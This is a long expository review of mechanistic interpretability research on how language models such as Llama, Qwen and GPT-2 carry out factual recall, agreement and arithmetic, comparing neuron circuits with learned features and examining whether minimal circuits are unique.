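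The researchers then replaced the activations of the Texas features in the original model with those of California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence for an intermediate step than a drop in the probability of "Austin" would be, because the model still named a capital, and it was the capital of California.

Edge weights alone are not enough to determine whether a feature needs all of its inputs or only one. Suppose a feature for "Austin" receives 3 from Texas and 3 from "say a capital". If its bias $b_t$ is −4, it needs both inputs, but if the bias is −2, either is enough. The edge weights are the same in both cases, so researchers have to ablate the inputs to find out whether the feature needs both.

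### What learned units leave out

The clearest drawback of using sparse features is the reconstruction error. Attribution graphs represent this error as nodes with no inputs, so an explanation that reaches an error node stops there. Error nodes also make circuits hard to compare by size, because each one counts as a single unit but is a whole vector that may contain many unexplained computations. A circuit of 100 features and five error nodes isn't necessarily simpler than one of 500 neurons.

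The number of features also depends on the dictionary. In feature splitting, a feature for cities in a small dictionary may become separate features for Texan cities, French cities and so on in a larger one. In feature absorption, a general feature stops being active where a specific one covers the same case. A feature for cities might respond to Houston but not to Dallas, because the Dallas feature already encodes that Dallas is a city. Ablating the city feature would then have no effect on the Dallas prompt. But splitting doesn't always change the size of a circuit much. In Gemma 2 2B, Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features were similarly sparse.

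Frozen attention patterns are a particular problem for explaining factual recall. The graph shows what a head copied from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the position it copied from. According to Geva, Bastings and colleagues, attention heads at the last position extract the attribute that fits the question. A graph with frozen patterns therefore leaves out part of how the model selects that attribute.

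Finally, a transcoder learns to match an MLP layer's outputs, but it could do so through a different computation. Adding the errors back makes the replacement exact on the original prompt, but it might still respond to a change differently from the original model. Researchers therefore need to intervene on the original model, as in the swap of Texas for California, to confirm the mechanism shown in a graph.

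### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Neurons avoid most of these problems, since they are part of the model and leave no reconstruction error. The usual objection has been that neuron circuits are much larger than feature circuits. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of MLP outputs as the neurons, when they should have used the hidden activations before the down-projection.

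They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four sets of sentences from Marks and colleagues, in which the verb must agree with a subject such as "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences for each set, kept the top $k$, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 further pairs. When they ranked units with integrated gradients, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs.

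This result is not very surprising, because a neuron's output vector generally has nonzero entries in most of the 4,096 output coordinates, so one neuron affects thousands of them. The scores fit this explanation. A few hidden activations had very large scores, and the highest-scoring ones were spread fairly evenly through the model, whereas the highest-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers.

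Autoencoder features still had a small advantage under integrated gradients. It disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to relevance patching (RelP), a method they developed at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*. Attribution patching multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the derivative of the score. RelP takes that derivative in a simplified copy of the model:

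$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial\, m(M_{\text{lin}}, x)}{\partial v} .$$

The copy $M_{\text{lin}}$ gives the same output as the model on the original prompt $x$, but treats three kinds of quantity as constants when calculating derivatives: the attention weights, the scaling factors in the normalisation layers, and the logistic factor $\sigma(z)$ in $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$.

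This helps, for example, at $z = -1.28$, where SiLU has its minimum. The output there is about −0.28, but the derivative is zero, so an ordinary gradient would attribute none of it to the input. RelP holds $\sigma(z) \approx 0.22$ fixed and uses it as the derivative. Multiplying this by $z$ gives the full −0.28.

Gated layers need one more rule because they multiply two inputs. If the inputs are 3 and 2, the output is 6, and each input times its derivative is also 6. The total credit would be 12, twice the output, so RelP halves both derivatives, which gives each input a credit of 3.

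Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked RelP against activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the patching results was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. But Arora and colleagues found that both methods had an average error of 0.08 on a benchmark of component circuits in Llama 3.1. Agreement with patching also doesn't show that RelP can find redundant units, because patching units one at a time can miss them too.

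With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement sentences, making the circuit about as sparse as those made of autoencoder features. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where Arora and colleagues ranked units with integrated gradients, hidden activations again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs. They also examined a 500-neuron circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries. The neurons selected at the subject and the following preposition were mostly in middle layers and related to the noun's number, while those at the last word were mostly in late layers and related to the verb's form.

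### What kept running

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so a six-token sentence has about 2.75 million units. The circuit contains 200 of them. The claim that these 200 suffice depends on what the researchers ablated.

In this experiment, they replaced the activations of MLP neurons outside the circuit with their averages and left the attention heads and token embeddings working as usual. Agreement needs attention when other words separate the subject from the verb, because only attention can move the subject's number from "secretaries" to "cars". In Gemma 2B, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found that agreement in both English and Spanish relies mainly on one attention head, which writes the subject's number into the residual stream at the last position. A small set of neurons in the final MLP layers then reads it.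 A circuit that counts only neurons would include that set but leave out the head.

The early layers may also have been partly exempt. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, following Marks and colleagues, excluded the first third of each circuit from their own agreement test. Arora and colleagues built on the same code but don't say whether they did the same.

The score is a fair measure of the neurons' contribution, though a limited one. Its zero point is the model with every MLP neuron set to its average value and attention still working, so the score excludes what attention does on its own. The near-perfect completeness also rules out a full backup among the other neurons, like the one in the eight-unit example.

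So, with attention intact and all other neurons at values typical of such sentences, about 200 neurons can supply nearly everything the MLP layers contribute to choosing between two forms of a verb. This is a strong result about MLP layers, but it doesn't show that 200 neurons could perform the task alone. It also doesn't show that the set is minimal, because Arora and colleagues took the highest-ranked neurons and did not test whether a subset would be enough (see the next section).

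A list of neurons also doesn't explain how they work together. After pruning, about 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons were still needed to keep faithfulness above 80%.

### The Dallas question in single neurons

Arora and colleagues also traced neuron circuits for 50 questions about state capitals in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They first excluded 12 neurons that were active on every dataset, much like the general-purpose neurons Balogh found in GPT-2. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they then kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely answers. They picked by hand 23 neurons whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude.

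| Group | Neurons | What some of the descriptions mention | Did steering change the top answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | Statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | (none given) | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "capital" | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" | Yes |

Steering a group of neurons meant multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state, which fits their supposed role and the two-step account. In a separate test, reducing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

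The match with Claude is striking, as Arora and colleagues say, but they chose the 23 neurons based on the neurons' descriptions, after the six categories were already known. The other 234 neurons may include parts of the mechanism that fit none of these groups. Steering tests whether the neurons can control the model's behaviour, and they chose the multiplier for each group. They don't report keeping only the 23 neurons, or only the 257, and ablating the rest, so this case study lacks the kind of evidence of sufficiency available for agreement.

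The circuit also doesn't show where the model stores the association between Texas and Austin. The "say a capital" neuron works for many states, so it can't contain the capital of any particular one. The "say Austin" neurons promote the answer, but one of them responds to words ending in "un", so it is unlikely to represent the city alone. The evidence that the model passes through "Texas" is stronger than the evidence for how it gets from "Texas" to "Austin".

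### Arithmetic with the early layers intact

Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found that models solve sums with a "bag of heuristics", in which different neurons respond to patterns such as a result within a certain range or with a certain last digit. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) asked in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* whether Llama 3 models use the same neurons when the sum is written in symbols, as a word problem and as Python code.

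For each of three formats, Naganna and colleagues shortlisted neurons from layer 16 upwards with attribution patching, then ranked the shortlist with activation patching. They kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three. In Llama-3-8B, a circuit of roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer came close to full faithfulness on addition and subtraction, and removing only the shared neurons quickly reduced the score. Random sets of the same size did much worse at preserving the answer, and removing them did little harm.

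| | Agreement (Arora and colleagues) | Arithmetic (Naganna and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated outside the circuit | All other MLP neurons | Other MLP neurons from layer 16 upwards |
| Left running | Attention heads | Attention heads and all earlier MLP layers |
| Ablated for a score of zero | All MLP neurons | All attention heads and all MLP neurons |
| Circuit size | About 200 in total, counted by position | About 100 to 500 per layer |

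The last 16 layers of Llama-3-8B would therefore contribute between 1,600 and 8,000 neurons to such a circuit. Naganna and colleagues claim sufficiency only within the late MLP layers, with attention and the earlier layers intact.

The zero point makes the faithfulness scores look better than this claim warrants. Suppose the full model scores 1 and the fully ablated model scores 0.2. If attention and the early layers alone score 0.6, a circuit with no neurons at all would have a faithfulness of

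$$\frac{0.6 - 0.2}{1 - 0.2} = 0.5 .$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how parts outside the circuit can raise its score. Comparing against random sets partly corrects for this, because the same intact parts raise their scores too. The gap between the shared neurons and random ones is therefore more informative than the shared neurons' faithfulness alone.

For sums that the model solved in one format but not in another, the researchers also copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. In addition and subtraction, copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the errors, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activations within a shared circuit. But the neurons come from layers 16 to 31, and a probe could read the answer from layer 19 onwards, so many of them act when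 the answer is already present. Copying their activations may simply insert the right answer. The result shows that the same neurons can deliver an answer in both formats, but it is weaker evidence that the model works out the answer in the same way.

### Neurons or learned features

The strongest argument for neurons is practical. Using them requires no extra training, and ablating one changes the model itself rather than an approximation of it. They also exist throughout a model's training, whereas a dictionary learned at one stage may not fit another. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should get as much as they can from neurons until they know more about what the true features are like.

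Marks and colleagues moved to learned features because single neurons are rarely interpretable. Sparse neuron circuits don't solve this problem, because even when only a few neurons matter, each may still do many unrelated things. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Their work on addition shows that a neuron can be easy to interpret within one task and hard to interpret outside it. One neuron in layer 21 contributes almost exclusively when a sum ends in 1, and its scores separate those sums from all others almost perfectly. Yet its automatic description is about the word "and" before a list. They found such neurons for all ten last digits. As a check, they looked for neurons that track remainders after division by 2 to 9, and found almost none except for 2 and 5, where the remainder depends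 only on the last digit. These neurons' role in addition is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence of searching through many neurons. Such a neuron may be a good unit for explaining how a model adds, but it would be a poor one for predicting what else removing it would change.

Learned features could do better at this, but the evidence so far is mixed. Li and Subramani's feature circuits were smaller than their neuron circuits but no more specific, though these features came from the residual stream. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features but not directly with transcoders, which are designed to explain what an MLP layer computes. They point out that Ameisen and colleagues didn't run that comparison either, since they selected the neurons in their baseline by activation rather than attribution.

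The choice of task may matter more than either side's results suggest. Nearly every English sentence needs agreement and there are only two forms to choose from, so a model can devote neurons to it. Superposition should be strongest for facts, because there are many of them and each is rarely needed. The athlete study found no small set of neurons for looking them up. A transcoder might describe such a lookup more briefly, with one feature for Texas and another for Austin. But the association between them would then be in the transcoder's weights, and tracing it back to the model's own weights could again lead to a very large number of neurons.

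## Searching for minimal sets and testing whether they are unique

The 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement may include some that the circuit doesn't need. They couldn't have checked every subset, because there are about $10^{60}$. Several studies from 2026 have searched for minimal sets, either by working with a few dozen layers or a dozen neurons, or by accepting a weaker kind of minimality. They usually found that the minimal set wasn't unique, but this could reflect either how the models work or how researchers test them.

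### Four grades of minimality

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality. They illustrate them with a toy network of six units and two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The network combines the units' outputs with XOR (written $\oplus$), which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The units compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0 .$$

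The equal pairs cancel, so the network always outputs $x_2$. A set of units is faithful here if, without the other units, it still outputs $x_2$ on every input.

| Grade | What must hold for a faithful set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular unit breaks it | All six units |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ |
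| Cardinally minimal | No faithful set is smaller | $\{v_1\}$ |

The set $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ fails if we remove only $v_2$ or only $v_3$, but works if we remove both. So a set can pass every test that removes a single unit and still contain unnecessary units.

Many searches are greedy, like the one Yao and colleagues used for knowledge circuits. They remove each unit in turn and leave it out if the rest still passes the test. For the 476 attention heads and MLP layers of Qwen3-1.7B, one pass takes 476 tests, whereas testing every subset would take about $10^{143}$. One pass doesn't guarantee even local minimality, because a unit that had to stay early on may become removable later. Repeating the pass until no more units can be removed does guarantee it, but can take up to about 113,000 tests.

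A locally minimal set can still be much larger than necessary. In the toy network, greedy search removes $v_6$ and then stops, because removing any other single unit changes the output. It ends with five units, although $v_1$ alone would be enough.

### When a search can guarantee its result

Greedy search fails here because adding a unit can break a faithful set. For example, $\{v_1\}$ gives the right output, but adding $v_2$ makes the output wrong. If adding units never broke a faithful set, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity, a single greedy pass would always find a subset-minimal set. Suppose the search kept unit $i$ because removing it would have broken the set at that point. The final set is a subset of that earlier set, so removing $i$ from it must also break it. Otherwise, adding the other units back would break a faithful set, which monotonicity rules out. Any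 proper subset of the final set lacks at least one of its units, so it fails for the same reason.

Language models don't reliably meet this condition, because some of their components make the right answer less likely. In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in Qwen3-1.7B with a test that can accept a circuit but reject a larger one containing it. They therefore used local minimality, counting a circuit as minimal if no single component could be removed without failing the test.

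Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity by making the test stricter. A circuit must stay close to the full model's output for every input in a continuous region. This must hold whatever activations the units outside the circuit take, within the range that an input region at least as large can produce. The guarantee also requires that any mixture of these activations counts as possible. They use verification software to prove that a circuit passes, instead of testing a sample of inputs.

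They tested the method on small image classifiers. In one experiment, they required circuits to match the model only over a region of inputs, and compared certified circuits with circuits found by sampling. Between 9.5% and 46.5% of the sampled circuits, depending on the dataset, matched the model throughout the region. All the certified circuits did, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 19.2 filters against 16.5 on one dataset of photographs. But each certified circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for sampling.

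The smallest circuit can be found using blocking sets, which are groups of units whose removal leaves no faithful circuit. Under monotonicity, every faithful circuit must contain at least one unit from each blocking set, and the smallest set that does so is a smallest circuit. In the eight-unit example, {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D} each block the answer, and {A, B} contains at least one unit from each. Listing only the blocking sets of up to three units gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. In some runs the greedy circuit's size matched this bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists. The verification software cannot yet handle large language models, so circuits in those models lack such proofs.

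### Self-repair

Removing a unit can also mislead a search, because other parts of the model may compensate for the loss. Wang and colleagues found one example of this self-repair, the backup heads in GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described another, the hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for an ablated one.

Suppose a head adds 3 logits to the right name, and ablating it causes a backup head to increase its contribution from 0 to 2 logits. The measured loss is 1 logit, a third of what the first head normally contributes. A greedy search that allows a total loss of up to 1.5 logits will discard the first head. Removing the backup as well would raise the total loss to 3 logits, so the search keeps it. The resulting circuit is sufficient and may be locally minimal, but it includes the backup, which the intact model hardly uses, instead of the first head, which the model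 relies on.

Parallel circuits have a similar effect on single ablations, but both circuits are always active. Recording the other units during the ablation can distinguish the two cases, because a backup changes its contribution while an independent parallel circuit does not. Alternatively, one can hold later components at their original activations while ablating a unit. They then cannot compensate, so the loss reflects the unit's direct contribution.

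Neither kind of redundancy is specific to attention heads, and both could affect factual recall.

### Which layers a fact has to pass through

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for minimal sets of layers that let a model retrieve a single fact. They asked which layers must process the tokens of a name before the model can answer a question about it. For example, the model completes the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German".

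Their first operation, lock, stops the processing of the name at a chosen layer. Let $O^{(e,\ell)}$ be the residual stream at the name's tokens after layer $\ell$. Locking copies it into all later layers at those tokens:

$$O^{(e,\ell+k)} \leftarrow O^{(e,\ell)} \quad \text{for all } k > 0 .$$

If the model still answers "German", the name needed no processing after layer $\ell$. For each model, the researchers recorded the earliest such layer on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly. The average was 4.61 in LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and 7.97 in Qwen3 8B, which has 36.

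The second operation, isolate, tests whether the name can skip some earlier layers. It uses a second prompt with a different name, such as Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". To isolate layers 4 and 8, the experimenter feeds Merkel's token embeddings straight into layer 4, and layer 4's output straight into layer 8. The other layers below 8 receive activations from the Gates prompt, so attention heads that read from the name in those layers get information about Gates. If the answer is still "German", the skipped layers aren't necessary.

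The search is greedy. Starting from the embeddings, it takes the longest jump that preserves the answer, then repeats from the layer it has reached. In the Merkel example, jumping to layer 5 changes the model's answer to "English", but jumping to layer 4 preserves it, and the next jump reaches layer 8. Leaving out any layer would require a longer jump that has already failed. The path is therefore subset-minimal, as long as no later choice could make a failed jump succeed. It need not be the shortest path, because a shorter first jump might lead to fewer steps.

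Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the layer they had found with lock. This often produced a second path for the same fact.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of primary path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
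| Average layer where alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The paper's description of retrieval as non-contiguous fits Qwen, where the average path skips two layers, better than LLaMA, where two-thirds of primary paths skip none. The reported lengths count the embedding as a step. Without it, LLaMA's average primary path contains about five layers and skips only 0.7, so it is often little more than the first few layers in order.

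A model may need several layers to recall a fact without storing the fact in all of them. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that some of the early layers may be combining the tokens of the name or converting the result into a form that a later layer can use. Each layer also includes its attention heads, so the paths don't show how much the MLP layers contribute. The researchers conclude that the common view of facts as stored in specific MLP layers is misleading. Their results rule out a model that looks up a typical fact in one step from the name's embedding. But the search could find the same paths if a single MLP layer stored each fact and the other layers on the path only prepared its input.

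The representation at the end of a path isn't always enough. In one test, the researchers gave it to all later layers but replaced everything at the name's tokens before that point with activations from the other prompt. LLaMA then failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen on 56.1%. On those facts, later tokens must also have used information from the name's tokens at earlier layers. Calling the fact "available" after layer 4.61 therefore assumes that the rest of the model can still use what the earlier layers passed on.

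The alternative paths show that later layers can do work that earlier layers normally do. About a third of prompts also allowed a hybrid path, which begins with part of the primary path and ends with part of the alternative one. Since the search was greedy and used only two limits on where a path could end, there are probably more paths than it found.

Hochman and colleagues leave open whether an undisturbed model uses these deeper layers to process names, or whether the alternative paths are leftovers from training. In the experiment, the experimenter delivers Merkel's clean embeddings directly to a layer that would normally receive the output of all the layers below it. If those lower layers failed in an unassisted model, the later layer would receive their faulty output, so the paths are not backups in the sense of self-repair.

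The depth of the alternative paths partly reflects the search, which always prefers the longest jump and no longer has an early limit. It also depends on what the skipped layers receive. When the researchers gave them the output of the last layer on the path instead of activations from the other prompt, the alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 in LLaMA and 20.87 in Qwen, roughly three to four layers deeper. Their lengths hardly changed, so the number of steps is a more robust finding than their location. Hochman and colleagues suggest that edits intercept a fact at a step it has to pass through, which is one possible explanation for the results of Hase and colleagues.

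### The Lion King neurons

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In a passage reproduced in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. (A pole is apparently the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation.) According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but objected that its definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose.

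One demonstration in the essay prompted a closer look at minimality. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes how Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a two-step riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. Cammarata used an attribution graph to find 18 "Lion King" neurons. Removing them made the model answer "Simba" and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. When he instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, that probability was 0.91.

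The random neurons are an appropriate control, and the result shows that the group affects the answer. It doesn't show whether four of the neurons would have been enough or whether 18 others would have worked just as well. Yavuz adds that the essay doesn't report how Cammarata chose the group's size or what kind of ablation he used.

### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Yavuz tested different neurons from Goodfire's, in much smaller models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. He selected groups of 12 MLP neurons and measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of each group. Six neurons in each group had the strongest measured effects, and the other six were the next strongest by a gradient estimate. He intervened only at the last token of the prompt. The single-author preprint is small, with ten or eleven questions per model in most analyses, but it tests every subset instead of the usual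 sample.

The effect of a subset $S$ is the amount by which it reduces the right answer's lead over a chosen alternative:

$$\Delta(S) = m_0 - m(S),$$

where $m_0$ is the lead in logits in the intact model and $m(S)$ is the lead after the intervention. If $\Delta(S)$ is larger than $m_0$, the alternative overtakes the right answer and the answer flips.

The first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capitals, each with two options such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. A subset's effect was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Zeroing the whole group also had much the same effect on rephrased questions and on ten new ones. These results would count as a success by most of the standards applied to neuron circuits.

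He then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the lead hardly changed, even when the other question had a different right answer. Each neuron's activation was nearly the same for every question, typically differing by 0.12 from its average, and the median size of those averages was 2.53. The model therefore depends on these neurons having roughly their usual values, but there is no sign that they carry information about Paris. A comparison with random neurons can't reveal this, because random neurons don't provide the same steady signal.

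The second study used two-step questions like Goodfire's riddle, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, which Yavuz calls the bridge, and then to Scar. He replaced neurons' activations rather than setting them to zero. The replacements came from a question about the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" He counted how often this made the model rank the bridge above the right answer.

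| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Answers flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer: median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped answers with two disjoint subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Flipping the answer rarely required all 12 neurons, and in many cases either of two minimal subsets with no neurons in common was enough. The smallest subset for the Lion King question had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. These groups were also more specific than those in the first study. They reduced the lead by at least 150% on their own question, but typically by only 9 to 18% on the model's other questions.

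Disjoint subsets need not be separate mechanisms, because simple addition could also produce them. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 2.5 logits, any three neurons are enough to change the answer, so there are 220 minimal subsets, and four of them can be disjoint. If the neurons have the same effects but the model is initially more confident, with a lead of 7.5 logits, it takes eight neurons to change the answer, and any two such subsets share at least four.

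The data fit this explanation fairly well. An additive model accounted for 84 to 90% of the variance in the subsets' effects, although a subset's effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of its members' effects. Disjoint subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the lead was below 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the difference is only suggestive. He also identified the disjoint subsets by comparing logits, without checking what answers the model would write.

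This intervention also doesn't fully show how the model finds Scar. As with the arithmetic neurons, the copied activations may simply carry an answer, in this case "Simba". Activations from a different two-step question also reduced the lead by about 85 to 92%, which suggests part of the effect comes from disrupting the original answer. The sets in the table are minimal only for producing this particular change, and only among 12 preselected neurons. A set the model needs to answer correctly could be quite different.

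### Circuits with almost nothing in common

A search can instead look for circuits that differ as much as possible, as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026; not the *Knowledge Localization* team) did in GPT-2. The method learns which edges to keep so that the circuit performs the task with all other edges set to zero. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for every edge it reuses.

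For the task of naming the person mentioned only once, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name in every example, but they shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. The researchers also found pairs with little overlap for eight other benchmark tasks, ranging from 5.1% to 11%.

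Twenty runs with the penalty produced circuits of about 930 edges on average, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Without the penalty, runs that differed only in their random starting points had just 20 edges in common. Established methods were unstable too. For example, a circuit found by attribution patching changed when the researchers replaced the names in the prompts, although the task stayed the same.

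Chen and colleagues contrast these circuits with backup heads, arguing that several mechanisms are already active in normal operation, without an ablation. But a circuit that works with everything else set to zero doesn't show this, because some of its parts may promote the right name only in that state.

Their smallest circuit, for example, has just three edges, which lead from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, from there to one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. On its own, it produces the right name in 86.7% of cases. The head receives no input that could direct its attention, so it should attend equally to all positions before the answer. The wrong name appears twice in these sentences and the right name once, so a head that lowered the score of every name it attended to would lower the wrong name's score more. Wang and colleagues had listed this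 head among those that normally lower the right name's score. If this explanation is correct, the circuit solves the task with a shortcut that is very different from what the intact model does.

Tsui and colleagues used a stricter test in Qwen3-1.7B. They replaced the components outside a circuit with their activations from another prompt, then used KL divergence to measure how much the model's probabilities for every possible next token changed. The divergence is zero if the probabilities stay the same. A circuit counted as sufficient if the divergence was at most 20% of that caused by replacing every component. They then trained a search policy, rewarding it for a sufficient circuit only if that circuit contained no other circuit from the same batch. This encouraged the policy to find circuits that were smaller and different from one another.

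For three subjects from a general knowledge exam, the search found 14, 10 and 8 circuits, with median sizes of 49 to 67 components. The circuits for the first subject used 189 different components, 7 of which appeared in every circuit. For the other two subjects, 15 of 230 and 10 of 136 components appeared in every circuit. The search may have missed some circuits, since the same method found about two-thirds of the minimal sets in logical formulas where the full list was known.

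A mechanistic explanation is identifiable if the evidence allows only that one. Méloux and colleagues (2025) studied whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to list every candidate. According to Yavuz, they found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Even a thorough search of these networks would therefore not have singled out one explanation. However, they trained the networks on toy tasks, and Chen and colleagues point out that the study's notion of a circuit differs from the one used for transformers.

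### Redundant models or weak criteria

All these alternatives could exist because the model has several mechanisms for the same behaviour, or because many sets pass the tests without corresponding to anything the model does.

Chen and colleagues give a theoretical argument for the first. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and the number of ways to choose 1,000 of them has more than 1,900 digits. If each edge contributes roughly additively to the output, then with so many possible subsets, very different ones must add up to nearly the same total. When the right answer scores well above the alternatives, small differences between these totals don't change the prediction. But this argument supports the second explanation just as well. A test that only checks which of two names scores higher will accept a huge number of subsets for the same reason, whether or not the intact model uses them as separate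 mechanisms.

Circuits overlap more when they have to reproduce more of the model's output. Edge Pruning, another method that learns which edges to keep, can require a circuit just to choose correctly between two names, or to match the model's full output probabilities. On the naming task, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% under the first requirement and 34% under the second. On a task about completing the documentation of Python code, the figures were 11% and 34%. The stricter requirement therefore rules out many alternatives. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra shared edges preserve the output in general and have little to do with the task. They may be right, because matching the full output also requires the parts of the model that handle ordinary text. Even so, a 34% overlap is far from uniqueness, and Tsui's families also passed a comparison of full output probabilities.

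If two circuits are independent routes to the answer, the model should still work when either one is removed and fail when both are. The two naming circuits don't fit this pattern, because removing the first from GPT-2 lowers accuracy to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remain. The second circuit is therefore not a working backup, either because it depends on the 96 edges it shares with the first or because other parts of the model overwhelm it. Backup heads are better evidence of redundancy, because they preserve the behaviour in a model that is otherwise running normally.

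The evidence therefore supports some real redundancy, but the number of alternatives found depends as much on the test as on the model. For factual recall, the layer paths show that a model can reach the same answer through different layers when an experimenter redirects the input. None of these studies isolates two sets of MLP neurons that are each sufficient for the same fact and shows that the intact model uses both.

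## Models built so that the right answer is known

Searches for minimal sets find many alternative circuits but can't show which of them a model normally uses. Ordinary training leaves no record that would settle this, because nobody chooses where a fact is stored and each step of gradient descent slightly adjusts nearly all the weights in response to a batch of unrelated texts. When causal tracing and integrated gradients gave different maps of the same facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues could argue for one method over the other, but they had no known answer to check either against.

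Researchers can control a model's training so that they know where a behaviour is located. They can let new information change only certain weights, remove the MLP layers before the model learns any facts, or train the model so that its circuits are small enough to check completely. These models are all unusual in some way, so the results may not fully apply to ordinary ones.

### Sentences written into chosen neurons

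Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, taught language models 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' training data predated 2021. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model, randomly picked 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons across all layers, and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model could recite the sentence. They then ran five localisation methods on the altered model and counted how many of the trained neurons each method found.

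One method ranks neurons by how active they are, a second uses integrated gradients, as in the work on knowledge neurons, and a third ablates neurons one at a time. The remaining two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. They learn a single mask over all the neurons that switches off as many as possible while the model can still reproduce the sentence.

All five methods did far better than chance, and the two mask-based methods did best. When the researchers had trained 0.1% of the neurons and used each method to select 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the trained neurons in three of four models. Random selection would find 0.5% of them. But most of each method's selections had to be incorrect, because it selected five times as many neurons as the researchers had trained. At 80% recall, 84% of the selected neurons are ones the researchers didn't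 train.

The known answer is also inexact, because it includes every neuron that was free to change. Training may have altered some of these very little, and the model might still reproduce the sentence without them. Leaving out such a neuron lowers a method's score, even though the omission may be correct.

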